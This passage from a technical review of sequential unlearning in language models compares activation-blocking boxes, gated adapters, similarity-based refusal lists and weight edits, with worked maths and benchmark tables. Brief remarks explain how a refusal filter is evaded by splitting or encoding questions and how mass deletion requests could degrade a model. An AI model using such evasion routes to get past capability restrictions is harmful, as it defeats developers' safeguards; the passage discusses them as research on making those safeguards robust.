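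Their alternative, PROD, gives the model a specific replacement target to learn at each position. It sets the probability of the snippet's actual next token to zero, discards the least likely alternatives and rescales the rest. Suppose the model gives 70% to the next token in the protected file, 20% to a second valid token, 8% to a third and 2% to implausible tokens. The new target gives about 71% to the second token, 29% to the third and nothing to the others. The model learns to continue with different but plausible code, and keeps much more of its programming ability. PROD offered the best balance between forgetting and HumanEval performance in all three of their tasks, which also covered insecure code and outdated library functions.

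The comparison probably favors PROD somewhat, because the older methods were trained only on the forget set. Adding a retain set of ordinary code might have kept their code syntactically valid. The result still matters for removing coding as a skill, because gradient ascent on just 100 files was enough to drive a coding score to zero. The score fell because the output was broken, not because the model had selectively lost programming knowledge. Jiang and colleagues did not test arithmetic or ordinary prose, so the same edits may have damaged those as well.

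## Blocking coding and arithmetic together in Llama-3-70B

Li and colleagues' own two methods act while the model is running and don't change its weights. Key Space Detection stops the answer, while Neuron Adjust lets the model answer but changes some of its activations. The team also used Key Space Detection to block coding and arithmetic together in Llama-3-70B, in one of the very few tests that remove two distinct skills from the same model.

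### Drawing a box around a skill

Key Space Detection works on the activations of feed-forward neurons. In Llama-3 models these are

$$v = \phi(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,z)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}\,z),$$

where $z$ is the input to the layer, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The result $v$, which Li and colleagues call the key vector, has one entry per neuron.

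To set up the method, a program runs the model on every prompt in the forget set, such as the MBPP coding problems, and records the key vector at the last token of each prompt. For each neuron $i$ it calculates the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the recorded activations. The box then contains every vector that satisfies

$$\mu_i - \alpha\sigma_i < v_i < \mu_i + \alpha\sigma_i \quad\text{for every neuron } i,$$

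where $\alpha$ sets the size of the box. When someone later uses the model, the program checks the key vector in the last feed-forward layer before each new token. If the vector is inside the box, the program stops the model and replaces its output with "Your query is not valid." Setting this up for Llama-3-8B took less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

In an invented example, a layer has only two neurons. On four coding prompts, neuron 1 has activations of 1, 3, 1 and 3, and neuron 2 has 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. The means are 2 and 0.5, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 2$, the box runs from 0 to 4 on neuron 1 and from 0.1 to 0.9 on neuron 2. A new coding prompt at (3.7, 0.6) falls inside, so the user gets the fixed message. An arithmetic prompt at (2.2, 1.8) falls outside because neuron 2 is out of range, although neuron 1 is within range. A request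 for a poem at (0.4, 0.3) falls inside and is wrongly blocked. Reducing $\alpha$ to 1.5 narrows the range on neuron 1 to between 0.5 and 3.5, which lets the poem request through but also the coding prompt.

Real boxes have to be much wider than three standard deviations. The last feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons, and a prompt is inside the box only if all of them are in range. If the activations were independent and normally distributed, a typical arithmetic prompt would have about 39 neurons out of range in an arithmetic box of three standard deviations, so almost no arithmetic prompts would be inside. Li and colleagues found that the box contained nearly all arithmetic prompts once $\alpha$ reached 15. Between 15 and 20 it contained all the arithmetic prompts and no coding prompts, and above 20 it also contained a few coding prompts.

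Such wide ranges suggest that most neurons have rare, extreme spikes. If so, most of the 14,336 conditions exclude very little, and a coding prompt probably stays outside the arithmetic box because a few neurons respond far more strongly to code than they ever do to arithmetic. This is enough to separate two known kinds of prompt, but it gives less assurance about a third kind that nobody measured. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real clusters may have irregular shapes, so a box can cover regions that contain other abilities.

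They also found no automatic way to choose $\alpha$, and instead picked a value at which Key Space Detection caused at least as much forgetting as Neuron Adjust. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

### Neuron Adjust and its single destination

Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately. Its inputs are the values just before the nonlinear function, which are called pre-activations. The program fits one bell curve to a neuron's pre-activations on the forget set, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and another to those on the retain set, with $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$. When the neuron takes a value $v$ during use, the program calculates how likely that value is under each curve, $p_f$ and $p_r$. If the retain curve fits at least as well, the value stays. Otherwise, with probability $p_f/(p_f+p_r)$, the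 program replaces it with

$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

The fraction measures how many standard deviations $v$ lies from the forget-set mean. The formula moves the value the same number of standard deviations from the retain-set mean, but in the opposite direction, so a value that was low for coding becomes high for arithmetic. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on coding, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on arithmetic. A value of 2 is one standard deviation below the coding mean. Its likelihood is about 0.24 for coding and 0.11 for arithmetic, so the program has about a 69% chance of changing it to 1.5, which is one standard deviation above the arithmetic mean.

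In the coding and arithmetic experiments, the team applied this only to the 0.5%, 1.5% or 3% of neurons whose means differed most between the two data sets. Adjusting more neurons removed more of the target skill and barely affected MMLU, but it slightly reduced retained coding performance.

Li and colleagues say that Neuron Adjust is optimised for forgetting a single skill, and they do not try it on two. They don't explain why, but the formula suggests a reason. Neuron Adjust has to shift the target skill's activations towards those of a retained skill. In these experiments the retained skill was arithmetic when the target was coding, and coding when the target was arithmetic. A developer using it to remove both would be pushing each skill's activations towards those of the other.

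The conflict can be exact. Write $c$ for coding and $a$ for arithmetic, and suppose that both adjustments act on the same neuron. Removing coding gives $v' = \mu_a - \sigma_a(v-\mu_c)/\sigma_c$. Removing arithmetic then gives

$$v'' = \mu_c - \sigma_c\,\frac{v'-\mu_a}{\sigma_a} = \mu_c + (v-\mu_c) = v.$$

The second adjustment restores the original value, and the coding ability with it, only if the two removals select the same neurons. Li and colleagues rank neurons by $\mu_f - \mu_r$. If they keep the sign of that difference, the two removals would select different neurons, but each would still push activations towards the skill that the other is meant to remove. A developer could probably avoid this problem by having both removals shift activations towards those of a third data set, such as general prose.

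### One skill at a time, and seven languages

When Key Space Detection was used to remove one skill at a time from the four models in the pruning test, it usually lowered the target score by more than 80% and the other skill and MMLU by less than 10%. It removed coding while keeping arithmetic, a task in which pruning had reduced the models to nonsense. These percentages are relative to the original score, so a model that scored 64.9% on MMLU could lose more than 6 points and still be within the 10% limit.

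The team also tried to remove reading comprehension from Llama-3-8B one language at a time. They used the English, Spanish, Hindi, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic versions of MLQA, in which a model answers questions about a supplied passage. After each removal they tested all seven languages, which gave a seven-by-seven matrix. The diagonal shows how much comprehension the model lost in the target language, and the other cells show the side effects on the other languages. Each removal started from the intact model, so the matrix doesn't cover combined removals.

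Neuron Adjust, now applied to 5% of neurons, worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi. Removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused a large loss in at least one other language. Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses a shared set of neuron values for these languages. They report that, for most of the languages, Key Space Detection caused a loss of more than 60% in the target language and less than 12% in the others.

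Two explanations fit the difference between the methods. The first is that Neuron Adjust changes any neuron whose own value looks typical of the target, so it can impair the model's response to a Spanish prompt that shares some neuron values with German. Key Space Detection acts only if the whole pattern fits. The second is that Key Space Detection removed less of some languages than of coding and arithmetic, and a check that stops fewer target prompts will usually stop fewer harmless ones too.

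### The joint result

To remove both skills together, Li and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B one box for MBPP, which tests coding, and one for GSM8K, which tests arithmetic. If a key vector falls into either box, the program stops the answer.

| Llama-3-70B (scores in %) | GSM8K | MBPP | MBPP+ | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 47.5 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 64.9 |
| Both skills blocked | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64.8 |

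Scores on both coding and arithmetic fell by more than 80%, while MMLU barely changed. Blocking doesn't change the weights, so the original model still answers any prompt the boxes miss. The scores therefore measure how well the boxes detect coding and arithmetic problems more than how well the model can solve them. If the boxes stop easy and hard problems equally often, the arithmetic box missed about 17% of arithmetic problems (8.1/47.5) and the coding box missed about 1% of coding problems.

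The baseline scores look odd because the model gets 64.9% on MMLU, whereas Meta reports 79.5% for Llama-3-70B and 66.6% for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Different prompts or a compressed copy of the model might explain part of the gap. The comparison before and after blocking is still informative, because both rows presumably come from the same set-up, but the scores are not directly comparable with results from other papers.

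### Why the order of removal cannot matter

Li and colleagues present this experiment under the heading of sequential forgetting. They describe the removal itself as simultaneous, however, and they give no scores for the model with only the first box in place. Running the two removals in sequence would have made no difference anyway. If $S_A$ is the set of prompts that the coding box stops and $S_B$ the set that the arithmetic box stops, the model with both boxes refuses

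$$S_A \cup S_B = S_B \cup S_A.$$

The same reasoning settles two of the usual questions about interference before anyone runs a test. Adding the arithmetic box can't release a coding prompt that the coding box already stops, so coding can't rebound. On a retained test, the questions lost to both boxes together are those lost to the first plus those lost to the second, minus any that both stop. In the notation for interaction,

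$$I_{AB} = \ell_{AB} - (\ell_A+\ell_B) = -\,\ell_{\mathrm{overlap}} \le 0,$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{overlap}}$ is the loss from questions that both boxes stop. The combined damage can never exceed the sum of the separate losses, provided that the developer keeps the size of each box fixed and the model gives the same answers each time.

This is an advantage for a company that serves a model from its own computers and wants to withhold several skills. It also means the experiment gives no evidence on whether coding and arithmetic interfere when developers remove them from the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the boxes.

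### What the boxes may be detecting

The nearly unchanged MMLU score suggests that general knowledge survived, but it raises doubts about whether arithmetic was removed. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, gives its size as 14,079 questions, so a change of 0.1 points amounts to about 14 questions. At least six of the 57 subjects are mathematics or computer science, with levels from elementary school to college. If the original model scored 50% on those six and the boxes prevented every correct answer in them, the average over subjects would have fallen by about 5 points instead of 0.1.

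The boxes therefore probably stopped very few of the mathematics and computing questions in MMLU, though this is an inference because Li and colleagues reported no MMLU scores by subject. Some of these questions don't require the blocked skills. A question about abstract algebra, for example, might involve no calculation. But elementary mathematics is close to what GSM8K tests, so removing that skill should lower scores on those questions.

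A plausible explanation is that each box picks out a type of prompt. The program builds the arithmetic box from activations at the last token of GSM8K problems, which are short stories that end in a question. The MMLU prompts in this experiment contained five solved examples, then a new question with four options. They probably all end with the same standard text, whatever the subject, so the key vector at their last token may be very different from that of a GSM8K problem even when the calculation is identical.

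The language experiment supports this interpretation. Removing each language, including English, lowered MMLU scores by less than 5%. MMLU is written in English, so the model could evidently still read English exam questions, even though Neuron Adjust had greatly reduced its English performance on MLQA. When Zhao and colleagues unlearned kinds of code, two tests of the same ability, MBPP and HumanEval, also gave conflicting results.

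Another possible explanation is the way MMLU is scored. Many evaluation programs compare the probabilities of the letters A to D without having the model write anything, so a check that only replaces written output would have no effect on the score. Li and colleagues don't say which procedure they used. Rewriting GSM8K problems as four-choice questions, and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions as free-text problems, would easily separate these explanations.

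### False alarms accumulate

Boxes can't damage the weights, but each new one can stop some harmless prompts. If each of $n$ boxes stops a fraction $p$ of harmless prompts, and the boxes make their mistakes independently, the fraction that at least one of them stops is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each box has a false-alarm rate of 1% and the boxes make mistakes independently, 20 boxes stop about 18% of harmless prompts and 100 boxes stop about 63%. To keep the total for 20 boxes below 1%, each box may stop only about 0.05%. Independence is a strong assumption. With 20 boxes at 1% each, the total could range from 1%, if they all made their mistakes on the same prompts, to 20%, if their mistakes never overlapped.

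Related skills are the main worry, because a false alarm is more likely on a prompt that resembles the target. Suppose a developer blocked six of the seven languages and each box lowered the remaining language's score by 12%, the upper figure that Li and colleagues give for most languages. If the losses were independent, that language would keep 0.88⁶, or 46%, of its original score. The actual losses may well be smaller, but a loss that looks tolerable for one removal can become serious after six, even though the model itself is unchanged.

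The joint experiment blocked only two skills, coding and arithmetic, and tested the retained abilities only with MMLU. Ordinary requests that mention numbers, such as scaling a recipe or explaining a bill, would have been a harder test for the arithmetic box.

### Keeping the boxes accurate after further training

Li and colleagues describe both methods as plug-in modules that developers can apply again after each update or round of fine-tuning, without affecting the model's ability to learn new skills. They report no experiment testing this, but the claim about learning is plausible because a developer can switch the check off during training and let the weights change freely.

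Applying the same box again is riskier because fine-tuning changes the activations that the box measures. In the two-neuron example, suppose training on medical notes raises neuron 2 by 0.6 on every prompt. Coding prompts that used to lie between 0.3 and 0.7 on that neuron now lie between 0.9 and 1.3, at or beyond the old upper limit of 0.9, so the box no longer catches them. In a real model, the box requires every neuron to be in range, so one badly shifted neuron out of thousands is enough for it to miss a prompt. The wide ranges offer some protection against small shifts, but a large shift would restore the skill at full strength without any training on coding, and nobody would notice unless they tested for it.

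Developers would therefore need to run the forget set through the updated model and calculate new means and standard deviations. This takes little compute, but the right $\alpha$ may have changed too, so they would also need to check the false alarms again. They must also keep the forget set, which is fine for public coding exercises but may be a problem for private records that someone has asked them to delete.

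### An adapter that acts only on matching prompts

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, built O3, a system for removal requests that arrive one after another. O3 also leaves the base weights frozen, but it changes the model's calculations when a prompt resembles something in a forget set.

For each request, O3 trains a shared LoRA adapter to give random wrong labels or refusals on the forget set. It also trains a separate detector for that request, using a smaller language model. When a prompt $x$ arrives, every detector gives it a weight between 0 and 1 according to how closely it resembles the detector's forget set. The largest of these, $w(x)$, controls how strongly the adapter acts:

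$$h' = Wh + w(x)\,AB\,h.$$

Here $W$ is a frozen weight matrix, $h$ is its input and $AB$ is the change that the adapter makes. A prompt unlike any forget set gets a weight close to 0, so the model processes it almost as the original would. Adding a detector can raise the largest weight but never lower it, so false alarms can accumulate, as they do with boxes.

The shared adapter creates a further risk, because training it to forget physics may disturb what it learned for biology. Gao and colleagues add a penalty,

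$$L_{\mathrm{orth}} = \big\lVert A_{t-1}^{\top}A_t \big\rVert^2,$$

which is small when the adapter's output directions after request $t$ are at right angles to those before it. They wanted this to stop one request from weakening another. In their test on four school subjects, setting the penalty to zero raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 9.3% to 15.3%, so it did help somewhat with forgetting.

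The penalty had a different effect in a test on CLINC150, where the model sorts users' requests into categories and O3 had to remove the categories for work, travel and home in turn. Accuracy on the categories that the model should have kept was 97.0% with the penalty but only 21.8% without it. Forgetting was about equally good either way. Sorting requests is also closer to a skill than the other targets, and O3 removed it least well. In the main experiment, accuracy on the removed categories was still about 40% after the third removal request.

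O3 did much better on facts. In a run of five requests, each to forget two invented authors from TOFU, its accuracy on forgotten facts rose only from 13.0% after the first request to 17.0% after the fifth, and its accuracy on general world facts went from 86.3% to 86.0%. SOPO, which fine-tunes all of the model's weights, went from 24.4% to 54.2% on forgotten facts and from 85.0% to 76.5% on world facts. A gate in front of the change therefore prevented most of the cumulative damage in this short run.

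As with the boxes, the knowledge is probably still there. On four-choice WMDP questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, O3's accuracy on forgotten topics fell to 12.8% for questions outside the forget set. Guessing would score about 25%, so this result suggests that the adapter either produces unusable answers or steers the model away from the correct option, which requires some information about which option is correct.

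Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on related science questions after removing the four school subjects. Accuracy on unseen questions from the last subject rose from 14.0% to 17.7% with O3 and from 27.9% to 58.2% with SOPO. The detectors may explain much of O3's resistance to relearning, because they can keep applying the adapter whatever knowledge remains in the base model.

### A growing list of forbidden questions

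*CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) removed the adapter as well. It uses a sentence embedder, a small model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. Before anyone makes a removal request, the developers train the embedder to place questions close to their paraphrases and far from look-alike questions that have different answers. Each request then only adds the vector of a forbidden question to a list. If a user's prompt is similar enough to anything on the list, the system returns a refusal such as "I don't know".

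Processing a new batch of requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with about 3 to 5.5 minutes for O3 and the methods that change weights. The longest run had ten stages, each removing selected private facts about three more people. Bae and colleagues report effective forgetting with very little loss throughout, whereas several weight-changing methods had stopped producing any output by the end.

The results also give direct evidence that false alarms accumulate. With Qwen3-1.7B as the underlying model, the first stage did not reduce word overlap with the correct answers on permitted questions about the same people. After ten stages, the overlap score on those questions was 0.575, compared with 0.614 for the original model. There was no loss on questions about people who had made no requests. The damage was small and concentrated near the targets, as one would expect from a similarity check.

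A second experiment added all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in three stages. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, fell from 82.56% to 82.31%, 81.90% and then 81.49%, a loss of about 1.3% of the correct answers. If false alarms continued at the same rate, storing 10,000 similar questions would eliminate about 15% of them. This is a rough extrapolation from a single run, but Bae and colleagues say that real systems might face thousands or millions of requests and that they have not tested such volumes.

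Bae and colleagues also tested O3 and got much worse results than its designers did. On the school subjects, O3 suppressed answers to the original questions but not to paraphrases of them, so its detectors seem to depend heavily on wording. On TOFU, its score for world facts dropped from 0.913 to 0.219 after three stages, while Gao and colleagues had measured almost no loss on the same kind of question. The two teams grouped TOFU's fictional authors and scored the answers differently. Bae and colleagues were also running a competitor's system, perhaps with settings that did not suit it. Still, the disagreement is too large to treat O3's stability as established.

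When users split a forbidden question into several parts, CURaTE caught only 41% of the attempts at its usual threshold. Lowering the threshold raised this to about 65%, but a lower threshold causes more false alarms. Encoding the question as a string of letters and digits also substantially reduced detection.

CURaTE has a more basic problem with skills, because it looks for prompts that mean roughly the same as a stored question. A new arithmetic problem about trains does not mean the same as a stored one about apples, so covering arithmetic would take an enormous list of questions or a very loose similarity threshold. Key Space Detection and O3's detectors learn from a whole set of examples, so they have a better chance of catching unlisted problems. Neither Gao's team nor Bae's tested coding or arithmetic, and their evidence on successive requests mostly concerns facts and school subjects.

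## Long runs of removals, from ten steps to three hundred requests

Blocking does not change the weights, so it can't show what dozens of edits do to a network. The best evidence comes from long sequences of unlearning, all of which remove texts or personal, copyrighted and harmful items rather than skills. They show how fast general abilities can decay under repeated removal, but removing a series of skills may have different effects.

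### Ten books, one at a time

In an early example, *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten old books that stood in for copyrighted ones. They then removed one book per step, beginning with *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. After each step they gave the model 100-token passages and measured how closely its continuations matched the real text. They also ran MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers another language model scores out of 10.

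One of the methods they tested subtracts task vectors. A task vector is the change in a model's weights when developers fine-tune it on some data. If $\theta_{t-1}$ are the weights before step $t$ and $\theta_t^{\mathrm{ft}}$ are the weights after fine-tuning on book $t$, then

$$\tau_t = \theta_t^{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{t-1}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \tau_t.$$

This is the same kind of subtraction that Reveal and Release used to remove coding.

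Dou and colleagues' own method, Stable Sequential Unlearning (SSU), adds two things to this. During fine-tuning, it trains the model on passages paired with the wrong continuations, which is meant to strengthen the forgetting. It also updates only the weights whose gradients are more than one standard deviation above the mean.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU (%), step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | MT-Bench, step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
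|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 58.2 | 31.0 | 20.0 | 8.17 | 7.57 | 7.43 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 66.2 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 8.20 | 8.19 | 3.92 |
| Gradient difference | 65.4 | 64.0 | 60.8 | 8.00 | 4.94 | 4.48 |
| NPO | 66.0 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 8.19 | 8.03 | 8.00 |
| SSU | 66.3 | 64.3 | 60.2 | 8.23 | 8.14 | 8.02 |

The model started at 66.2% on MMLU and 8.18 on MT-Bench. Every method had damaged it to some extent by the tenth step, including SSU, which lowered its MMLU score by 6 points. Testing after only one removal would have missed most of this damage. Task-vector subtraction looked harmless on both tests after one book, but eight books later the model scored zero on MMLU.

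Which methods appeared to be failing also depended on the test. Gradient difference kept MMLU scores fairly stable, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.03 to 4.94 between the fourth book and the fifth. With gradient ascent, the MMLU score ended below the 25% expected from guessing, but the model still held a decent conversation.

In the other model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, MMLU scores did not reflect an almost total collapse. After gradient difference had been applied to six books, the model scored 60.7% on MMLU, the same as at the start. But its MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.5 to 2.7, and its continuations of unrelated books shared about a fifth as many words with the real text as before. With gradient ascent, the model still scored 60.5% on MMLU after the third book, but after the fourth it scored zero on every measure.

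These figures don't give a clean curve of damage against number of removals, because Dou and colleagues removed the books in only one order. Almost every method did badly at the fifth step, *Pride and Prejudice*. At that step, gradient difference broke down in both models, task-vector subtraction broke down in Mistral, and gradient ascent lowered Llama's MMLU score by 17 points. Perhaps models start to fail after roughly five removals, or perhaps that book is unusually harmful to remove. Repeating the experiment with the books in a different order would have distinguished between these explanations.

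The experiment also gives little evidence that the model had memorised the books in the first place. The original model's continuations of *Sherlock Holmes* scored 0.153 for overlap with the real text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its continuations of books outside the fine-tuning set scored 0.138. SSU brought *Sherlock Holmes* down to 0.143. With so little memorised text at the start, the results show much more about how each method damages the model's other abilities than about how well it removes a book. The scores of some earlier books also rose again after later removals.

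### How the changes add up

Task vectors make it easy to see why the same number of removals can do very different amounts of damage. After $T$ steps, the total change in the weights is the sum of all the task vectors with the sign reversed. Its squared length is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\tau_t\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{s<t}\tau_s\cdot\tau_t.$$

Suppose every change has the same length $d$. If the changes are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), every product $\tau_s\cdot\tau_t$ is zero and the total length is $d\sqrt{T}$. If they all point the same way, the total length is $dT$. Ten removals therefore move the weights 3.2 times as far as one removal if the changes are orthogonal, and 10 times as far if they are aligned. For 300 removals, the figures are 17 and 300.

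Real changes should fall somewhere in between. If $c$ is the average cosine between pairs of changes (0 for orthogonal, 1 for aligned), the length is

$$d\sqrt{T\,\big(1+(T-1)c\big)}.$$

A cosine of 0.01 adds only about 4% to the total over ten removals but doubles it over 300. Extrapolating from short runs is therefore unreliable, because a small component shared by every removal has little effect after ten steps and can dominate after a few hundred.

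The changes made by fine-tuning on different books probably share a component. Each time Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a book, they taught it both to reproduce that book's sentences and to continue English prose after a standard instruction. Subtracting the change takes away a little of both, and the general skill is the same for every book.

If the original weights are close to the best ones for some retained ability, the prediction error on that ability should rise with roughly the square of the distance from them, at least at first. Orthogonal removals then do damage in proportion to $T$, so the damage from each adds up and the interaction defined earlier is zero. With aligned removals, damage grows in proportion to $T^2$. Two of them do four times as much damage as one, so the interaction is twice the damage from a single removal. This assumes that the ability is equally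 sensitive to changes in every direction, which is surely false in a real network.

*Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* presents a method intended to enforce the square-root case by storing gradients from earlier removals and removing the part of each new update that lies along them. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, try to make each change smaller instead. Their method, ALKN, also subtracts task vectors, but it masks much of the gradient during the fine-tuning so that fewer weights change, and it adjusts the strength of each removal according to how the target relates to the others. They report better forgetting and less damage than existing methods on three datasets.

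### Exponential growth in knowledge editing

Adding up equal steps can't explain when the models in the book study collapsed. Dou and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after the fifth book for Llama and after the third for Mistral, so the later steps should have moved the weights much less. Yet Llama's MMLU score under task-vector subtraction fell from 35% to zero at the ninth book, and three of Mistral's collapses also came after the cut. Either the models were already close to collapse, or the earlier damage was making each further step more harmful.

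Research on knowledge editing has found a mechanism of the second kind. Knowledge editing changes single facts in a model's weights, for example to record a new prime minister. Like repeated removal, it involves long sequences of small changes to the same weights, though it is not itself a form of removal. Researchers have measured those weights more closely in knowledge editing than in unlearning.

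The usual measure is the norm of a weight matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 edits to two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with four different methods. The norms of the edited matrices rose under every method, and scores on eight standard tasks, including MMLU, fell. Growth alone is probably not the problem, because they found that norms also rise during ordinary fine-tuning, which does no such harm. They suggest that fine-tuning avoids the harm because all the layers grow together. These editing methods enlarge only a few matrices.

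How fast the norm grows depends heavily on the editing method. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the norm of the edited matrices had grown to more than 10 times its original value with the editor MEMIT and about twice with the newer AlphaEdit. They argue that this growth helps the edits succeed because larger outputs from the edited layers outweigh those from other layers, and that this is also why general ability suffers. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports a larger rise, from 106 to 20,947, in the norm of one GPT-J matrix over 10,000 edits.

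Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain how growth can become exponential. An editor changes a matrix $W$ so that one input vector $k$, which might represent "the capital of Malaysia", produces a new output $v_{\mathrm{new}}$ in place of the old output $v_{\mathrm{old}} = Wk$. In the simplest version,

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_{\mathrm{new}}-v_{\mathrm{old}})\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^2}, \qquad \lVert W'\rVert^2 = \lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_{\mathrm{new}}\rVert^2-\lVert v_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k\rVert^2}.$$

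The matrix therefore grows whenever the new output is longer than the old one. In their measurements, the squared length of both outputs rose with the squared norm of the matrix, but that of the new output rose faster. A larger matrix leads the editor to write a longer output, which enlarges the matrix further. Each edit then multiplies the squared norm by a factor slightly above 1. If that factor were 1.002, the norm itself would be 2.7 times its original value after 1,000 edits and 20 times after 3,000.

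They break the loop by rescaling every new output to a fixed length, measured on the unedited model, before writing it into the matrix. Average editing success at the end of long runs rose from 51.9% to 89.3%, and the editors lasted more than four times as long before they started to fail. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues get a similar benefit by penalising growth directly and stopping the optimisation of each fact earlier, and they report 10,000 edits without loss on their general tests.

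Task-vector subtraction could plausibly have its own feedback loop. If earlier removals have damaged the model's general command of English, fine-tuning it on the next book will partly repair that damage, because better English helps to predict any English book. The method then subtracts the repair along with the rest of the fine-tuning change, which pushes the model further from its original weights. If the fine-tuning undoes a fraction $k$ of the existing damage, measured as a distance in the weights, the subtraction multiplies that distance by $1+k$. With $k=0.2$, ten steps multiply it by about 6. Dou and colleagues did not test for this or report the size of their weight changes, but such a loop would explain why the steps that ruined the model were often the later and smaller ones.

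### Three hundred requests

Xu and colleagues tested their method, FIT, on a much longer sequence of removals. They had GPT-4o write 600 items for a new benchmark, PCH, 200 in each of three categories. The personal items are profiles of invented people, the copyright items are made-up research papers and code snippets, and the harmful items are texts such as rumours and conspiracy theories. Removing a code snippet here means removing that one text rather than the ability to program.

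They fine-tuned each model on all 600 items and then removed 300 of them, one request at a time. They compared the unlearned model with a reference model, a separate copy fine-tuned on only the 300 items to be kept, which shows how a model behaves if it has never seen the forget set.

Llama-3-8B was already declining steeply after 25 deletion requests under plain gradient ascent. This is also a security problem, because an attacker posing as ordinary users could send a burst of such requests to wreck a company's model.

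Xu and colleagues propose three causes for such collapses. The first is overlap between requests. If $n$ requests contain nearly the same text, their gradients point in nearly the same direction and add up to about $n$ times one gradient. The model then loses common words and phrases along with the private details. The second is instability from applying the same unlearning algorithm every time, which they argue also pushes the weights persistently in one direction. The third is drift, where the weights end up too far from where they began because each request changes parts of the network that have little to do with it. These causes are related, since overlap and a fixed algorithm both produce the aligned case in the calculation above, which results in drift.

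FIT has a remedy for each:

- Filtering deals with overlap. The program cuts each request into chunks and compares them with all earlier requests. If a chunk resembles something already removed, the program measures how much the model's prediction error on the request changes when it leaves the chunk out. It drops the chunk only if the change is small. This second check matters because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look almost the same but contain different private facts.
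- An importance score decides which algorithm to use. The score measures how sharply the prediction error would respond to small changes in the request's input vectors. Requests with low scores get aggressive training on random labels, those with medium scores get NPO, and those with high scores get NPO with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.
- Layer selection limits drift. The program switches off each layer in turn, records how much the prediction error on the request changes, and then updates only the quarter of the layers that matter most.

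The theoretical case for the importance score has a gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the score limits how much the error can change when the input changes slightly, but unlearning changes the weights, and a request could be sensitive to one kind of change without being sensitive to the other. They acknowledge this and rely on experiments to justify using the score. Filtering, like Key Space Detection, also requires the developer to keep some record of what people have asked to have deleted.

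### A forget score that counts over-forgetting as failure

Most unlearning scores reward a model for doing as badly as possible on the forget set. The PCH score, Forget Degree, rewards it for doing as badly as the reference model. Let $F$ be the unlearned model's performance on the forget set, combining the probability it gives to the right answer, its word overlap with that answer and its token-by-token accuracy. Let $F_Q$ be the same figure for the reference model. Then

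$$\text{Forget Degree} = \max\!\left(0,\ 1-\left|\frac{F}{F_Q}-1\right|\right).$$

Retain Utility applies the same formula to the retain set. Suppose the reference model scores 0.4 on the forget set, perhaps because some answers are easy to guess. An unlearned model that also scores 0.4 has a Forget Degree of 1, and one that scores 0.3 or 0.5 gets 0.75. A model that scores 0.8 gets zero because it retains far too much of the forget set. A model that scores 0 also gets zero because it misses even the answers that a model without the knowledge could guess.

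A low Forget Degree is therefore ambiguous without the other scores. Gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B had a Forget Degree of zero at every check from the 60th request on, but its Retain Utility and GSM8K scores were also zero, so it had plainly destroyed the model. NPO ended with 0.12 on Forget Degree and 0.09 on Retain Utility, but it kept much of the model's general ability. Most likely it had erased nearly everything the model learned from PCH, including the half it was supposed to keep.

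### General ability after the last request

The table gives the final scores on MMLU and GSM8K for the reference model and each unlearning method. PISCES finds and erases the internal features associated with a concept. The KL penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions on the retain set.

| After 300 requests (scores in %) | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, GSM8K |
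|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference model | 66.0 | 58.8 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 24.5 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Random labels | 24.8 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 0.0 |
| PISCES | 25.6 | 0.0 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Gradient difference | 62.2 | 47.1 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| NPO | 58.4 | 50.8 | 72.1 | 57.9 |
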